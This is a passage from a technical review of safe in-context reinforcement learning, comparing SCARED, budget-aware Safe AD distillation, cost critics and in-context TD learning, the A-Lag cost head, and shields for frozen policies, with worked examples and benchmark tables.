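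The first half could be true but useless without the second, because there might be no fixed point to reach. The Lagrangian example shows how this can happen. It has a bold policy (return 1, cost 10), a careful policy (return 0.4, cost 0) and a budget of 5. For a single episode, $L_\Sigma$ is $1 - 5\lambda$ for the bold policy and 0.4 for the careful one. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 0.12, the bold policy scores higher and exceeds the budget, so $\lambda$ rises, and when it is above 0.12, the careful policy scores higher and stays under budget, so $\lambda$ falls. The policies tie at exactly 0.12, but choosing either one moves $\lambda$ again. Training would therefore alternate between them, and the designer would end up with whichever policy was current when training stopped.

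If the agent can choose between the policies at random, the duality gap closes and a fixed point exists. Choosing each policy with probability 1/2 gives an expected cost of exactly 5 and maximises $L_\Sigma$ for any multiplier of at least 0.06. This mixed policy therefore satisfies the theorem's conditions, even though it exceeds the budget in half of all episodes.

Moeini and colleagues leave a full proof that training converges to a fixed point out of scope. They argue that if violations persist, the multiplier will eventually exceed the largest $\lambda^*_k$, after which the best policy for that multiplier is feasible. This argument requires finding the best policy at every update, but the code instead takes gradient steps on a network, using critic estimates that contain errors. A designer could measure whether a trained network stays within budget on its training tasks, but has no practical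 way to verify that no other policy would score higher.

The guarantee also does not extend to unfamiliar tasks. The optimisation problem is written for a new task the agent has never seen, but the updates can only use returns and costs from training tasks. A fixed point of the actual training would therefore satisfy the budget on average over those training tasks. Unlike the regret bound for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, SCARED's theorem has no term for the difference between training and test tasks, so the only evidence about how the agent behaves in a room with obstacles in new places comes from experiments.

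### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED in five environments:

| Environment | Hidden from the agent | Episodes and steps per episode | Test budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Goal and obstacles in a grid | 50 episodes of up to 30 steps | 1 to 10 |
| SafeDarkMujoco, with a Point or a Car robot | Goal and obstacles in an open arena | 20 of up to 75 | 10 to 50 |
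| SafeVelocity, with a HalfCheetah or an Ant robot | The speed above which running incurs a cost | 20 of up to 75 | 0 to 5 |

In SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco, both goals and obstacles shift from the centre to the edge between training and testing. The two running tasks are easier in this respect because their test speeds come from the same range as their training speeds. The baselines were Safe AD and two meta-learning methods that update their weights on each test task, SafeMeta and MAML with a cost penalty.

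Averaged over 100 budgets, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. Safe AD also improved on both measures in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly and by less. With the Point and Car robots, Safe AD's return improved but its cost did not fall. With the Ant, its cost rose and its return fell as the context grew. SafeMeta achieved good returns in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations, and MAML did not combine safety with high return in any environment.

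With SCARED, a larger budget led to a higher total return in every environment. The cost of the highest-cost episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it, as one would expect from a multiplier that responds to the worst episode that actually occurred. In SafeDarkRoom, Safe AD's return was fairly high at small budgets but declined as the budget grew, even though the experimenters raised its target return along with the budget. This may be because a high cost input makes the student act like an early, unskilled version of its teacher, though Moeini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

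SCARED may be more cautious than it needs to be. In the Q-Barrier paper, Kwon and colleagues ran it as a baseline in SafeDarkRoom with budgets from 1 to 15, averaging 8. Its mean cost was only 1.66 per episode, and its mean return was 0.62. With a budget near 1, SCARED's total return over the deployment stayed below 10, while the same kind of policy with a shield exceeded 40 and still kept to the budget. But a low cost does not always mean a low return. With the Car, SCARED's cost averaged about 3 after the first episodes, against budgets of 10 to 50, and it still reached a return of 0.9 by around the seventh episode.

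### Context length, data and a fair comparison

In SafeDarkRoom, SCARED did better with longer contexts, while Safe AD did best with the shortest one tested. Moeini and colleagues gave SCARED contexts of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps, and Safe AD contexts of 100, 500 and 1,000. A context of 1,500 steps holds the entire deployment, so no obstacle the agent has encountered drops out of it. They suggest that it is harder to learn which distant events matter from a fixed dataset, whereas an agent that trains online can find out by experimenting.

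The short context makes safety harder, because Safe AD loses its record of an obstacle after going four full-length episodes without touching it.

Safe AD also depended heavily on the amount of data. Of the models trained on 100%, 50% and 5% of the dataset, the one given 5% failed to learn and acted randomly in unfamiliar rooms. Moeini and colleagues also tried data that was easier to produce. They recorded one optimal policy with random actions mixed in, and reduced the randomness to imitate an agent improving. A model trained on this data did not generalise to the new rooms. Random errors don't show how an agent searches for a goal or what it does after a collision.

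The results are good evidence that SCARED works on these benchmarks, but only weak evidence that distillation can't, because Safe AD may have trained on too few tasks. Kwon and colleagues report in their later distillation paper that this Safe AD trained on only eight tasks per environment. SCARED drew a new task for every history, which comes to more than 600 rooms in a million steps. Even 18 training tasks were too few in Laskin and colleagues' Dark Key-to-Door experiments. In SafeDarkRoom, Safe AD did have more experience (about 4 million steps, against 1 million for SCARED) and a larger network (about 25 million parameters, against 6 million).

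### Demonstrating how to search within a budget

Kwon and colleagues replaced the teacher in Safe AD. They note that the original version had a negative return in every episode with both running robots. With the HalfCheetah, it was safe, never incurring any cost, but it was useless for the task. With the Car, it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

They argue that PPO-Lagrangian is the wrong algorithm to learn from. Its training histories show a policy improving under one cost limit, but not how an agent should search for a hidden goal at low cost or change its behaviour when little budget remains. Their own teacher uses rules to do this. It searches until it finds the task's hidden feature, then switches to an expert policy that exploits the discovery.

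In their DarkRoom, a 13-by-13 grid with 50 obstacles, the search goes as follows. At each cell, the teacher tries a move that it has not tried there before with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\min(B/15,\, 1)$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget, and otherwise it waits. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. If its cell has no untried move left, it walks by a known route to the nearest cell that has one. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest known path without an observed cost. With the Point and Car robots, the teacher gives known hazards a wider berth once it has spent more than half its budget. With the running robots, the first cost ends the search, since it reveals that the robot has exceeded the hidden speed limit.

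A teacher with 15 left in its budget tries a new move at every step. With 5 left, it does so with a probability of 40%, and with nothing left, 10%. But the rules force a new move after two waits in a row, so a teacher that has used up its budget still tries one about every 2.7 steps while untried moves are available. In the training rooms, the teacher exceeded its budget in about 5% of episodes.

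Unlike earlier teachers, this one meets a condition for good imitation: it bases its decisions only on observations, rewards and costs that the student also receives. To check this, Kwon and colleagues reran the DarkRoom teacher on the logged observations alone, and it reproduced every history. But the teacher remembers all 50 episodes, while the student's context in DarkRoom is 100 steps long, so the student can't copy decisions that depend on older collisions. On the test rooms, the student exceeded its budget in 23% of episodes. Some of the difference between student and teacher may come from the new obstacle positions, since Kwon and colleagues didn't run the teacher on the test rooms for comparison.

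### Fixed and varied budgets

The main experiment on the data varied the teacher's budget. In one dataset, Kwon and colleagues always gave the teacher the largest budget, 15 in DarkRoom. In the other, they drew a new budget between 1 and 15 for each history. The student receives the target return and the remaining budget at every step. This time, the cost input means the remaining budget both in training and at deployment.

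They measured how many combinations of these two inputs the data contained by dividing the possible values into a 20-by-20 grid and counting the occupied cells. With a fixed budget, the DarkRoom data occupied 179 of 400 cells. A small remaining budget appeared only after the teacher had collided many times, so the student never saw an episode that began with a budget of 2. With varied budgets, the data occupied all 400 cells.

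The table shows Safe AD's results on the test tasks, averaged over three training runs. The final return is the mean over the last three episodes.

| Environment | Occupied cells, fixed to varied | Change in final return with varied budgets | Change in cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 179 to 400 | +0.17, to 0.89 | −0.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 315 to 400 | +37, to 207 | −0.8 |
| Ant | 279 to 400 | +38, to 351 | +1.0 |
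| Point | 40 to 40 | nearly doubled, to 0.17 | +0.8 |
| Car | 40 to 40 | doubled, to 0.49 | +1.5 |

In the two navigation tasks the return can only be 0 or 1, so the data can cover at most 40 cells, and the fixed-budget data already covered all of them. Varying the budget still spread the steps more evenly over those cells.

The DarkRoom result is the most convincing because all three training runs improved in both return and cost, and the share of episodes over budget fell by 8.5 percentage points. With the HalfCheetah, cost fell in all three runs but return fell in one of them. With the Ant, the change in cost ranged from −2.0 to +3.7 across runs, so the average is not very informative. With the Point and Car robots, the student reached the goal more often but incurred a higher cost, which may or may not be a good trade for an operator.

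Part of the benefit comes from familiarity with varied budgets. All the students faced varied budgets in the test, but the fixed-budget student had trained only on histories that started with the largest one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also did not train a student on a teacher that ignores its budget, so the experiment can't separate the value of a budget-aware teacher from the value of more varied inputs. The mismatch still offers a lesson for choosing training data, because the budget is only a number in the student's input. If the data don't show what a careful agent does with a budget of 2, the imitation loss doesn't train the student to be careful when an operator enters a 2.

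SCARED does not depend on examples in this way, because it penalises the agent's own overspending. It does need a simulator that provides a cost signal and lets the agent overspend. The new Safe AD needs hand-crafted search rules, experts and switching events for each kind of task, as well as recorded teacher behaviour, which came to about 15 million steps for DarkRoom alone. No one has compared the two methods directly. Kwon and colleagues left SCARED out because it trains online, and their DarkRoom is larger than the one in which Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED.

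A more cautious teacher also does not reliably produce a more cautious student. Kwon and colleagues collected data from two experts in each environment, one about half as good as the other. The stronger expert was also safer. On HalfCheetah, it exceeded the budget in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% for the weaker expert. Yet a student trained only on the stronger expert had a mean cost of 8.4 and exceeded the budget in 30% of episodes. When a quarter of the histories came from the weaker expert, the student's mean cost was 2.2 and it exceeded the budget in 11% of episodes. On Ant, the two students exceeded the budget in 48% and 15% of episodes, respectively. Perhaps the weaker expert's mistakes gave the student examples of how to recover. The student trained only on the stronger expert also had a much higher return, so it may instead have run faster and closer to the limit, then exceeded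 it through small errors of imitation.

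## Working without a cost critic

A distilled student can overspend through small errors of imitation, and its output gives the operator no warning, because it consists only of action probabilities. Many constrained reinforcement learning algorithms also train a cost critic, which estimates the cost-to-go of a move. For an episode of $m$ steps, that is

$$Q_c(s_t, a_t, H_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{m} c_i \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t, H_t\Big]$$

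where the expectation assumes that the agent makes the move $a_t$ and then follows its current policy to the end of the episode.

### What a cost critic does

Suppose an agent in the grid world has a budget of 5 and has already hit three obstacles. It can move to either of two cells known to be free, but one leads into a part of the room where it usually hits four more obstacles. Both moves have an immediate cost of zero. The critic predicts a cost-to-go of 4 for the move toward those obstacles, which would bring the total to 7, so the agent can avoid that move before it exceeds its budget.

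The same number serves as a training signal. A total of seven collisions doesn't show which moves caused them, so SCARED uses its cost critic to direct the penalty at moves with a high predicted cost. A shield also needs a cost prediction, because it has to compare a proposed move's cost with the budget before the agent makes the move. SOOPER uses this comparison to determine whether to switch to its cautious prior.

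If the designer trains several critics, the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. If five critics predict 2, 2, 3, 2 and 9 collisions, the average of 3.6 is within a remaining budget of 5, but a pessimistic rule would use the highest prediction, 9, which exceeds it. An auditor can also enter a state and a move, read the predicted cost and compare it with the cost in a simulator. After an accident, this helps show whether the critic underestimated the cost or the actor chose the move despite a high predicted cost.

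| Function | Purely distilled policy | SCARED at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts later cost before a move | Lost | The actor does not consult the critic |
| Supplies a training signal for the constraint | Replaced by the teacher's actions | Used in training only |
| Gives a shield a number to test | Lost | Possible if the operator keeps the critic |
| Estimates uncertainty | Lost | Needs several critics |
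| Lets an auditor inspect the judgement | Lost, apart from the action probabilities | Possible if the operator keeps the critic |

The remaining budget, which both kinds of agent receive as an input, replaces some of what a cost critic provides. It can make a policy more cautious as costs mount. It also allows a crude audit by entering a remaining budget of 10 and then of 1 for the same history and comparing the action probabilities. But it reflects only past costs, not the number of future collisions.

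How the budget enters the network may also matter. In the distillation paper, Kwon and colleagues also trained a version of the constrained decision transformer on the teacher data. It had the same backbone as Safe AD, but received the target return and budget in a prefix to the context instead of at every step. For budgets of at most 15, its mean cost per episode was 22.1 on HalfCheetah and 43.2 on Ant, compared with 3.7 and 5.6 for Safe AD. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this baseline used Safe AD's training settings instead of its own.

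### Temporal-difference learning in the forward pass

A network without a critic might still compute values on the way to its actions. Some transformers provably can. They use temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard way of training a critic, which revises the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. With features $\phi(s)$ and weights $w$, the estimate is $w^\top\phi(s)$, and the TD error of a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ is

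$$\delta = r + \gamma\, w^\top \phi(s') - w^\top \phi(s)$$

The update adds $\delta\,\phi(s)$, usually times a step size, to $w$. If costs take the place of rewards, the same procedure estimates future cost.

The original construction comes from *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, restate it and extend the theory. The transformer uses linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. Its input has one column per observed step, containing $\phi_i$, $\gamma\phi_{i+1}$ and the reward, and a final column for the state whose value the user wants. That column contains $\phi_q$ and zeros. The constructed attention weights change only the bottom entry of each column. If $y_j$ is this entry in column $j$ and $y_q$ is the one in the final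 column, each layer computes

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \sum_i y_i\, \phi_i^\top(\gamma\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j), \qquad y_q \leftarrow y_q - \sum_i y_i\, \phi_i^\top \phi_q$$

At the start, $y_j$ is the reward, which is also the TD error when $w = 0$. Algebra shows that after every layer, $y_j$ is still the TD error of step $j$ and $-y_q$ is the current value estimate. The network therefore performs one round of TD learning per layer without explicitly representing $w$.

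Suppose a context has two steps, from A to B at a cost of 0 and from B to the end at a cost of 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a separate feature for each state. The bottom entries start at 0 and 10. The first layer leaves the estimate for A at 0 but changes A's TD error to 9, because B now has a predicted cost of 10. The second layer raises the estimate for A to 9, the correct value, so information about a cost moves back one step per layer.

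Depth therefore limits foresight. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of layers grows, if the input lists every state with its expected successor. After $L$ layers, the error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 30 layers, this is 4%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 74%, and bringing it below 1% takes 459 layers. The policies trained by Kwon and colleagues have six layers, and their episodes last up to 30 steps in DarkRoom and 200 in the running tasks. If such a policy did one TD update per layer, its estimate would miss any cost more than six steps away. (A trained network might of course have found a faster method.)

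Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* by letting a one-layer model generate intermediate results. Each generated column contains the weights after one more TD update, and the model appends it to its input before computing the next. The error shrinks geometrically with the number of generated columns until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience in the context. Up to logarithmic factors, the floor on the squared error is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of steps in the context, so a context four times as long cuts the floor to a quarter.

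Wang et al. and Xie et al. only evaluate a fixed policy. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, cover algorithms that also improve the policy. They construct a single linear-attention block that performs an update of SARSA, which applies TD learning to state-action pairs. The block takes a stretch of experience and the current weights $w$ and outputs the updated weights. Ordinary code then builds a policy that mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value, uses it to collect more experience, and calls the block again. A second construction updates both an actor and a critic.

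### Whether training finds these weights

The paper that introduced the TD construction also trained transformers by TD learning on many random tasks, and their weights converged to the constructed ones. It proved a weaker result, for a single layer only, that once the weights enter a certain set, the expected updates keep them there. That set contains the constructed weights but also others.

Wang and colleagues prove that the constructed weights are a global minimiser of the pretraining loss in the limit of infinite depth, when all layers share their weights and most entries are fixed. The loss is the size of the expected training update, which is the product of the TD error and the gradient of the network's output. As the depth $L$ increases, the error shrinks like $\gamma^L$ and the gradient grows no faster than $L^2$, so the product goes to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\gamma^L L^2$ is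 still about 38 at 30 layers and drops below 1 only at about 85, so we can infer little from the limit about a network of ordinary depth. Other weights may also minimise the loss, and the theorem does not establish that training reaches any minimiser.

The experiments are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a 30-layer model in 20 runs, each on 20,000 random variants of a small chain of states. The average weights matched the construction apart from mild noise. The pattern was the same when they replaced the TD target with a Monte Carlo target, the total reward from a 200-step simulation, which doesn't use an estimate of the next state's value. The model therefore didn't learn TD by copying its training algorithm. Xie and colleagues found their own construction in ten runs with 5,000 tasks, even though training could change every entry of the weight matrices.

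Liang and Lai prove actual convergence, but under more favourable conditions. Their model learns from a teacher's updated weights, and training converges exponentially if it starts close enough to a solution and the training tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, they started from small random values, with the irrelevant blocks of the matrices set to zero, and recovered the constructions for both SARSA and actor-critic after 5,000 random tasks. On 100 new tasks, the trained blocks closely tracked their teachers. The SARSA block also found the shortest safe path around a cliff in a task unlike those in training. But the result depends on the architecture and the input. Single-head versions with softmax or ReLU attention did not match the teacher, though two ReLU heads were enough. When Liang and Lai replaced a precomputed quantity in the actor-critic input with raw features, the model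 no longer recovered the exact actor update.

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove global convergence for another construction, but only for an auxiliary training objective that involves just the relevant attention weights. They mainly study how much of the history TD learning needs, which depends on the directions that the reward vector spans as the learned transition probabilities act on it repeatedly. In one example with 24 states and 2,000 recorded steps, 12 columns are enough to reproduce 30 updates exactly. This compression raises a safety problem because costs generally span other directions, so a context compressed for reward can discard information needed to estimate future cost.

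### From a constructed value to a cost estimate

In all these models, the designer knows where the value is, either in the bottom entry of the last column or in the weights that the model outputs. A policy trained by distillation has nonlinear layers and no assigned place for a value, and its loss does not require one. The theory makes it plausible that such a policy computes something like a value, but an operator could not read it directly from the model.

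The policy may also not need a value estimate. For example, a student can copy the DarkRoom teacher's search rules without estimating how many collisions are still to come.

If a network does compute a value, it may estimate future reward, because it was trained on reward, while a safety decision needs an estimate of future cost. With the constructed weights, an operator could easily get a cost estimate by running the model again with costs in place of the rewards. That estimate would still describe the policy that produced the context. If the agent explored recklessly in its first few episodes and carefully afterwards, the estimate would mix the costs of both.

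Unvisited states cause a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues assume that the context covers every state, which is false for an agent that has just entered a new room. When each state has its own feature, the original construction starts every estimate at zero and changes it only if the agent visits that state. This may be harmless for reward, but for cost it means assuming that every unvisited state has zero cost, and a safety estimate ought to avoid such optimism.

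A designer can look for a hidden cost estimate by training a small extra layer to predict cost from the policy's internal activations. Accurate predictions would show that the activations contain information about cost, but not that the policy uses it or that the layer will stay accurate in rooms with a different layout. A-Lag uses such a layer, but only to predict the next step's cost.

### A penalty on the next step's cost

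A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian) adds a cost head to the Safe AD model. The head is a single linear layer that takes the activations $u$ that the policy uses to choose its action and predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(u,a)$ of each action $a$. Kwon and colleagues train it by least squares on the recorded costs divided by their standard deviation $c_0$. They stop this loss from updating the rest of the network, so the underlying policy has the same training objective as Safe AD.

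At deployment, A-Lag lowers the probability of actions with a high predicted cost:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid u) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid u)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(u,a)}$$

Suppose the policy gives equal probability to a free cell and an obstacle, and the predictions are correct. If $c_0 = 0.25$, hitting the obstacle has a scaled cost of 4. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the probability of choosing the obstacle falls from 50% to about 8%.

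The robots' actions are continuous, so the policy is a normal distribution for each component of the action, and the head predicts a quadratic cost. Reweighting gives another normal distribution, with its mean shifted towards lower predicted cost. If the predicted cost is a straight line with slope $g$ and the policy has variance $v$, the mean moves by $-\lambda g v$. When the variance is small, the mean therefore hardly moves unless the multiplier $\lambda$ is large.

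The multiplier starts at zero in each deployment and changes only between episodes:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Pi_{[0,\lambda_{\max}]}\left(\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{C_k - \delta}{B_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $C_k - \delta$ is the episode's cost minus the budget, $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in that environment, and $\Pi$ keeps the result between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. In DarkRoom, $B_{\max}$ is 15, and both $\eta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are 1. With a budget of 5, a first episode with a cost of 14 raises the multiplier to 0.6. Each later episode with a cost of 4 lowers it by about 0.07, so nine of them return it to zero. The penalty comes too late to affect the first episode, when an unfamiliar room is often most dangerous.

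Using training tasks, Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to the largest tested value that kept the final return above 75% of what it was without a penalty. $\lambda_{\max}$ ranges from 1 in DarkRoom to 30 with the Point and Ant robots.

They prove that a larger multiplier cannot increase the expected predicted cost if the context stays the same:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}[\hat c(u,a)] = -\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}\big(\hat c(u,a)\big) \le 0$$

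Raising $\lambda$ shifts probability from actions with above-average predicted cost to those with below-average predicted cost. If the head predicts the same cost for every action, the variance is zero and the multiplier has no effect. This could happen in a new room, where the head may have no basis for telling one unknown cell from another.

The proposition does not imply that real costs fall. The head could be wrong, and different actions lead to a different context. The training data make some errors likely, because the head learns only from actions that the teacher took. In DarkRoom, the stronger teacher never repeats a move that incurred a cost, so its histories contain almost no examples of what happens when an agent makes the same mistake twice. The weaker teacher takes some random actions after finding the goal, which may supply some of the missing examples.

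### Cost and return with A-Lag

The table compares Safe AD with A-Lag, and with A-Lag when its multiplier stays at zero. Costs are means per episode. Returns are final returns, which are success rates for the Point and Car robots.

| Environment | Cost: Safe AD | Cost: A-Lag, $\lambda = 0$ | Cost: A-Lag | Return: Safe AD | Return: A-Lag, $\lambda = 0$ | Return: A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
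| DarkRoom | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Point | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| Car | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 | 0.489 | 0.506 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 206.7 | 220.9 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 350.9 | 289.0 | 286.4 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. With the Point and HalfCheetah robots, the differences in cost are small enough that they could come from the choice of test tasks.

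The middle columns show how much of this is due to the multiplier. At $\lambda = 0$, A-Lag and Safe AD train the policy on the same objective, so Kwon and colleagues attribute differences between them to variation between training runs. That variation accounts for nearly all of the Ant's loss of return, since its return was already 289.0 at $\lambda = 0$. It also accounts for the Ant's lower cost, which the multiplier then raised from 3.54 to 4.08.

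The best evidence for the method comes from DarkRoom and the Car and HalfCheetah robots, where turning on the multiplier lowered the cost in all three training runs. The Car's cost fell the most, from 14.28 to 11.80, but its success rate also fell, from 51% to 46%. In some environments, changing the multiplier during deployment mattered less than having one. In DarkRoom, a fixed value of 0.3, chosen on training tasks, gave almost the same cost and return as the adaptive version.

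A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the data. Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison with half as many histories per task and five mixtures of the stronger and weaker teachers. A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of the 25 combinations of mixture and environment. When the data came only from the weaker teacher, A-Lag's mean cost with the Ant was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD.

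### When the harm comes later

Because the head predicts only the next step's cost, A-Lag can make an agent less safe even when every prediction is correct. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between two routes. The first has a cost of 0 now and 10 later, and the second has a cost of 1 now and 0 later. The policy initially gives them equal probability, and costs are unscaled ($c_0 = 1$).

| Multiplier | Probability of the first route | Expected immediate cost | Expected total cost |
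|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.6 |

The expected immediate cost falls, as the proposition requires, but the total cost rises. The update between episodes then raises it further. With a budget of 5, every episode on the first route is over budget and raises the multiplier, which makes the first route more likely in the next episode. Under the DarkRoom settings, the multiplier tends to drift towards its upper limit of 1, where the expected cost is 7.6. If an operator responded to the rising costs by raising that limit, costs would rise further.

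A good base policy limits the damage. If the student has learned from its teacher to take the first route only 1% of the time, a multiplier of 1 raises this to 2.7% and the expected cost from about 1.1 to 1.2. But this protection comes from imitating the teacher, and it is weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where a correction at deployment would be most useful.

Delayed costs also occur in the benchmarks. A running robot that has passed the speed limit keeps incurring costs while it slows down, and the teacher for these tasks reserves part of its budget for those costs. A-Lag's head doesn't attribute them to the action that took the robot over the limit. This may be one reason the multiplier raised the Ant's mean cost, though Kwon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

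The obvious remedy is a head that predicts cost-to-go, and the same group's Q-Barrier method uses predictions of future cost to filter actions. In the example, the correct predictions would be 10 for the first route and 1 for the second, and a multiplier of 1 would reduce the probability of the first route from 50% to about 0.01%. The recorded histories contain the later costs, so a designer could train such a head on existing data. However, those costs depend on how the teacher continued the episode. If the teacher was good at escaping dangerous places, the head would learn to predict low costs for entering them, and a less skilled student would rely on those predictions.

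## Shielding a frozen policy at deployment

A cost head learns what to avoid from recorded histories, so gaps in those histories cause gaps in its predictions. A *shield*, which checks each proposed action before the agent executes it, can instead rely on a written model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a shield. The shield's safety guarantee holds for any policy, including a frozen transformer whose learning rule nobody can read. But it holds only if the model is correct, and operators use ICRL largely for environments they can't model in advance.

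### Computing the safe states in advance

The method needs a *safety specification*, which states what must never happen, and an *abstraction*, which is a simplified model of the environment. The abstraction must include every event that can occur in the real environment, though it may also include some that never do.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The algorithm treats this as a game in which an opponent picks the flows and the controller sets the valve. It computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the tank is safe, but if the controller opened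 the valve, 6 litres could flow in before it was allowed to close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, it opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the post-posed version works with a fixed policy, and that the policy needs no information about the shield.

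The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses actions. Every action that passes the shield keeps the system in the winning region, and every state in that region has at least one such action, so the system never leaves it. For an ICRL agent, the guarantee therefore holds even if the transformer copied its teacher badly or earlier collisions are no longer in its context.

The difficulty is obtaining the model that a shield needs. In the water tank, the designer knows the limits on the flows, and only the heater's energy use, which affects the reward, is unknown. In the safe ICRL benchmarks, the shield needs the positions of the obstacles or the speed limit, but these are hidden. An abstraction that covers every possible room in the grid world has to allow for an obstacle in any cell except the start, so a shield that forbids all collisions would keep the agent at the start.

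If the specification allows five collisions per episode, the shield can enforce the earlier rule of stepping back after each collision, which needs no map of the room. Stepping back is a form of planning ahead. For example, suppose waiting on an obstacle counts as another collision, and the agent is standing on an obstacle after its fourth collision. The shield must block a move to an unknown cell, because a fifth collision there could leave the agent with no free cell to step to. The rule's guarantee covers unfamiliar rooms, but it still allows five collisions per episode however much the agent has learned.

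An incorrect abstraction can disable the shield. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. A shield built exactly this way would then allow every action. A designer could instead have the agent stop when it detects a mismatch, provided that stopping is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that needing a model is the main downside of their approach, but argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

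### Shielding with a hidden state

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, extend shields to agents that see only part of the state. Their shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states compatible with the agent's observations. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent can still avoid every forbidden state from all the states that remain possible. The designer has to list every transition that can occur, but doesn't need to know their probabilities. For rules that only forbid certain states, the list can include transitions that never happen. If the list omits a transition that can happen, a guarantee this strong is generally impossible.

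Including the map in the hidden state gives a shield for unknown rooms. Suppose the room matches one of three floor plans. The agent may enter any cell that is free in all three, as long as it can reach the cell safely. If plan A has its goal in such a cell and the agent finds no reward there, the shield can rule out plan A and open the cells that only plan A had blocked. The agent thus learns about obstacles without hitting any. With all $2 \times 10^{22}$ maps possible, however, finding one cell free gives almost no information about the next, so a ban on collisions again confines the agent to the start. The computation would also be far too large. By comparison, the model for one of the pursuit tasks that Carr and colleagues tested has 4,232 states.

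In six simulated tasks, agents that learned without a shield violated the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never violated it. Unshielded agents still made unsafe choices when Carr and colleagues gave them the belief support as an extra input. The belief support summarises what has happened so far, but an unshielded agent that has this summary, or a long context, still has to try an action to find out that it is dangerous.

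### Learning the model during deployment

If the designer can't list the possible transitions, the shield's model has to come from data. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, infer a state machine from observed behaviour and build shields from it. In the grid world, such a model would contain an obstacle only after some agent had hit it, so the shield could not prevent the first collision.

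*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) restricts the unknown part to a few bounds, which an inference module estimates from observations. The system has a tolerated probability of failure, such as $10^{-6}$, and each estimate uses up part of it. If too little is left, the module skips the estimate. The agent can suggest how to use this tolerance, but its suggestions may depend only on which observations are available, not on their values. Otherwise, it could presumably wait for unusually favorable data and then request an estimate. A tiny tolerance requires only moderately more data. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, estimating a mean between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 takes 150 observations with a 5% chance of failure and 691 with a one-in-a-million chance.

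*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses unknown dynamics, such as a change in friction. Its *function encoder* learns a set of basis functions in advance. At deployment, the encoder fits weights to observed transitions by least squares and predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the basis functions. The shield samples actions from the policy and rejects those predicted to bring the agent too close to danger.

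The required distance from danger depends on *conformal prediction*, which uses past prediction errors to estimate how large the next one could be. In the basic version, with $t$ past errors and a tolerance of 5%, the margin is the error with rank $\lceil 0.95(t+1) \rceil$ when sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 past errors, this is the 95th smallest. With 18 or fewer, the rank exceeds the number of errors, so no finite margin has the required guarantee. In a new room with 20-step episodes, a shield that used only errors from that room would have no valid margin for almost the entire first episode. The basic version also assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is doubtful when the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The adaptive version adjusts the margin over time.

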